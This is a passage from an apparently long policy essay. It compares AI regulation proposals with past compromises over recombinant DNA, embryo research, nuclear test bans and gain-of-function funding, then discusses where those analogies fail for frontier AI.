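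A ceiling could still be part of a fair trade if it began only when the federal duties did. In the worked example, starting the preemption on 1 July 2028 instead of 1 July 2027 would close the gap in which companies faced neither state nor federal audits. Drafters could also suspend the preemption whenever the Commerce Department had no licensed auditor available, which would give companies a strong reason to press the department to license one quickly.

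## How earlier compromises over dangerous research and weapons ended

The oldest law on frontier models, the EU's AI Act, dates only from 2024, so nobody can yet tell whether its compromises will last. Governments and scientists struck similar bargains over other dangerous work long before. Biologists agreed to a voluntary pause and then to graded safeguards, Britain licensed embryo research up to a fixed limit, the nuclear powers banned some bomb tests but allowed others, and the United States stopped paying for certain experiments on viruses.

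### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, mostly *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* recalls one fear, that a cloned gene might enable the bacterium to spread cancer. Other biologists thought such dangers were far-fetched and wanted to get on with the work, but neither side had any data.

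A National Academy of Sciences committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg met in April 1974 and recommended a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, a federal advisory committee to draft guidelines, and a conference, according to *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry. In a public letter that July, the committee asked researchers to stop giving bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and to stop splicing in DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. Other work could continue. No law required anyone to comply, but scientists widely did.

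The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced most of it with four grades of containment, from minimal to high. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. The *Summary Statement* of the meeting, by Berg and four colleagues, warned that the match between risks and containment would "need to be reexamined from time to time".

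That clause made the deal easier to accept, because people who thought the precautions excessive could expect them to be relaxed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued strict rules for its grantees in June 1976. Specialists then concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to start an epidemic. In an experiment published in 1979, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria and gave them to mice. The virus infects mice easily, but the altered bacteria hardly ever did. NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most ordinary experiments. Congress debated several bills on the subject but passed none.

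The organisers of Asilomar had kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. Genetic modification of people came up again in 2015, once the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it practical. Berg was among the scientists who publicly urged restraint, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

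Britain's dispute over embryo research was mainly a moral one. Some people believe that an embryo has the same right to life as a child, while others see no serious objection to studying one for a few days to improve fertility treatment. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to examine the issue. Its 1984 report recommended allowing research for up to 14 days after fertilisation, although three members opposed any research at all.

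The committee had a biological reason for the figure. A line of cells called the primitive streak appears at about 15 days. It is the first sign of the body's layout, and after that an embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock also wanted a limit that inspectors could enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records."

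Parliament took several years to accept the compromise. In February 1985 members of the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, though it later ran out of time. In April 1990 they voted by 364 to 193 to allow research within the 14-day limit. Scientists had lobbied hard between the two votes, and there had been a general election, so the limit alone does not explain the change.

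The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 requires a licence for research on human embryos and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to issue these licences. HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers, calls the Authority the first regulator of its kind in the world. The Authority can't license anyone to keep an embryo beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. Keeping an embryo past this limit is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, and only Parliament can change the limit.

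For about 25 years, Britain's limit on how long researchers could keep embryos alive hardly restricted their work, because they couldn't keep embryos alive that long anyway. Two publications in early 2016 first raised the possibility that they could, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes a collection of views on legal limit*. Scientists now destroy embryos at the limit because the law requires it, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause also demanded little when the company made it, and the company dropped it within three years. The British rule survived after it began to restrict research, probably because researchers couldn't rewrite it themselves and risked prison if they ignored it.

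Pressure to change the 14-day limit on embryo research has since grown. In 2024, the HFEA itself recommended extending it to 28 days (BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Many participants in a British public dialogue also supported some extension, for reasons such as preventing repeated miscarriages (BioNews' *Public open to doubling of 14-day limit on embryo research*). But Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, says that scientific possibility isn't a sufficient reason to change the law, because ethics and public opinion matter too (*HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*).

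The government told Parliament in July 2025 that it had "no current plans to extend the 14-day limit" (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025). In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that there was no time in the current session for immediate reform of the Act (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Nuffield Council was due to finish reviewing the rule that autumn, and in December the limit was still 14 days.

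The moral dispute also continues. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos purely for research. Previously they could use only embryos left over from fertility treatment. According to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026), the new law keeps the 14-day limit and bans implanting the embryos. A central committee must approve each project. Aleteia's *Les Pays-Bas autorisent la création d'embryons humains pour la recherche* (2026) quotes a senator who called the proposal morally reprehensible and feared it would lead to further loosening.

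The British Act also has gaps that nobody could have foreseen in 1990. It doesn't cover the embryo models that researchers can now grow from stem cells, which are subject only to a voluntary code. The Nuffield Council wants new rules for these models but warns against treating them as embryos, which it says has effectively halted the research in Australia. The Act's licences also cover only physical clinics, while some fertility companies have moved online. When the online provider Apricity closed suddenly in December 2024, its patients couldn't turn to the regulator.

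Even inside the clinics, the HFEA's main penalty is to suspend or remove a licence. It can't impose fines, and it hesitates to close a clinic while patients are in treatment. It asked for wider powers in 2023, but Parliament has not amended the Act since 2008. An AI regulator whose only penalty was to shut down a model used by millions of customers would have the same difficulty.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

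By the late 1950s fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed people around the world, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all testing. They stopped testing in 1958 while they talked. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and the United States soon followed.

The main obstacle was verification. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but often couldn't distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites, while the Soviets regarded inspections as espionage, according to the encyclopedia entry *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*. *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (Brac, 1984) says that the United States first sought 10 to 20 inspections a year and came down to seven, while the Soviet Union would allow three. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that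 even officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many they needed.

The two governments were only four inspections a year apart, but they also disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would cheat, and no number between three and seven would have settled that. A and B, the invented negotiators who disagreed about AI risk, would have the same trouble agreeing on a pass mark for a test.

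The negotiators got past the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. On 2 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew his offer of inspections and stopped insisting on a comprehensive ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The Western governments had long favoured a treaty that didn't cover underground tests as their fallback, according to a collection of diplomats' recollections (ADST, 2016). After years of stalemate, the three countries agreed on a text in 12 days (JFK Library, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*) and signed it on 5 August.

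The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It permits them underground if no radioactive debris leaves the country (Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*). To win over the military and the Senate, President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Underground testing then increased, according to EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out well over a thousand more tests before they stopped in the early 1990s. France and China never signed the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons,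 because underground tests are much more expensive.

People worried about radioactive milk got most of what they asked for from this compromise, but those worried about the arms race got little. The first group's success probably hurt the second, since a campaign against testing is harder to sustain once the fallout has gone.

The treaty's preamble committed the parties to keep seeking an end to all tests. A comprehensive ban opened for signature 33 years later, in 1996. Earthquake science had improved by then, but the politics had to change as well. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in a 1987 missile treaty, and the following year American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. The US Senate rejected the comprehensive ban in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

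### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or other organism new abilities, and the disputed ones can make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011 two laboratories revealed that they had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets through the air. Supporters argue that such work helps doctors recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Critics reply that one laboratory accident could start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent.

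On 17 October 2014, after several safety lapses in federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing proposals before funding them. A proposal needed this review only if it was reasonably likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced version of a pathogen with pandemic potential. The rule exempted surveillance and vaccine work and did not cover privately funded laboratories. Over the next few years, the reviewers saw only a handful of projects.

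The argument returned with Covid-19, because some people suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan that had received American money. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The White House complained that researchers had used "subjective interpretation" of earlier policies to evade oversight (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025)). Fair or not, the complaint shows how a definition that leaves room for judgement can revive a dispute.

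Trump also suspended funding "until a safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy" was ready, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). Officials missed the 2 September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order.

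The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. It forbids federal funding for research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and either aims at one of these outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one. Borderline proposals go to a single independent body, which should normally decide within 90 days. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

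The policy still relies heavily on judgement. Researchers first decide whether their own proposals might be dangerous, although the independent body may audit up to a quarter of those they declare harmless. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) argue that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. The same disagreement led to the pause in 2014.

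The policy also leaves out two large areas. Officials concede they need new legislation to stop privately funded work. Purely computational research, including software that designs new organisms, remains legal unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor AI's use in biology without banning it.

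Both funding halts were to last until the government had written a better policy. The first lasted 38 months. The second continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviewers. The policy gives them until 16 January 2027 to do so, more than 20 months after the halt began. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause AI development until a similar condition was met. These precedents suggest that such a pause could last for years even if nobody deliberately delayed the rules.

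### What answered the open questions

| Question left open | What became of it | Answered by |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is ordinary gene splicing? | NIH relaxed its rules from 1978 | Evidence |
| May scientists modify human embryos to make babies? | Reopened in 2015 and still disputed | Nobody |
| What is the moral status of an embryo? | The Dutch Senate split 38 to 35 in 2026 | Nobody |
| Should the 14-day limit move if embryos can live longer? | The regulator says yes; Parliament hasn't acted | Nobody yet |
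| How can a country check for underground tests? | Moscow accepted inspections in the late 1980s | Political change, helped by better instruments |
| Which virus experiments are too dangerous to fund? | New federal policies in 2017, 2024 and 2026 | Political change, for now |

Evidence alone settled only one of these questions. It helped that scientists could test the feared harm cheaply on mice and that NIH could relax its rules without a vote in Congress. The disputes over embryos are about values, so no experiment will end them. The value of gain-of-function research is partly a factual question, but critics want to stop the experiments that would answer it.

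Evidence also changed rules only by loosening them. Scientists who wanted more freedom had a strong reason to gather reassuring data and take it to NIH. The rules on virus research did become stricter, but that took a pandemic whose origin is still disputed and a change of president. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, but anyone who accepts a weak AI law in the hope that evidence will strengthen it should ask who will have a reason to collect that evidence.

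The 14-day rule has kept its original limit longer than any of the other compromises. It passes three of the four tests proposed earlier for a compromise: anyone can observe the trigger, a regulator decides whether a laboratory has complied, and research stops by default. It fails the fourth because both sides still contest it. The limit has lasted partly because only Parliament can change it, which is also why the regulator's proposal for 28 days has made no progress.

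### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause on AI argued that society had already paused other potentially catastrophic technologies, including gain-of-function research. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, makes a broader version of the argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which includes the moratorium on recombinant DNA among many cases of people holding back a useful technology. These examples show that people do sometimes slow down, but the gain-of-function pause applied only to public funding and had ended more than five years before the letter appeared.

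The clearest difference between 1970s genetic engineering and frontier AI is private money. Most genetic engineers then worked at universities and depended on public grants, so NIH could enforce its rules by withholding funds. In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Berg advised scientists at public institutions to agree with the public on rules for a new technology as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the field. By that standard it is already too late for an AI version of Asilomar, since private companies build nearly all frontier models. The British embryo law is a more useful precedent, because it binds private clinics as well as public ones.

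AI also moves much faster. British researchers needed about 26 years to reach the limit that Parliament set in 1990. Companies had already passed California's compute threshold when the state adopted it in 2025. Researchers had four years between the moratorium and NIH's first big relaxation to learn whether their fears were justified. AI researchers would have far less time if the AI Futures Project is right about the pace, though the difference matters much less on slower forecasts.

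Competition was weaker in biology too. A geneticist might lose some publications during a seven-month moratorium, while an AI company could lose its lead and billions of dollars in sales. The test ban did involve fierce rivals, but each could keep improving its weapons through underground tests. The treaty also survived even though France and China refused to sign, because neither country was close to overtaking the superpowers. An agreement to slow AI might not survive if China refused to join, because China is only months behind.

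The last difference is how easily outsiders can detect the activity. Radioactive debris from an atmospheric test drifts across borders, where anyone with the right instruments can collect it. An AI training run leaves no such trace, though it needs many specialised chips. Mauricio Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), argues that this need for chips could make large-scale AI development about as verifiable as nuclear weapons have been, if governments prepare well in advance. For example, they would need ways to inspect chips without exposing companies' secrets.

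Baker's argument is strongest for large training runs. It is weaker for a company's use of a finished model to design the next one, which inspecting chips might not reveal. The negotiators in 1963 left underground tests out of the ban because they couldn't verify them, and the arms race continued through those tests. An AI law that restricted only releases, because they are easier to see, would leave a similar gap.
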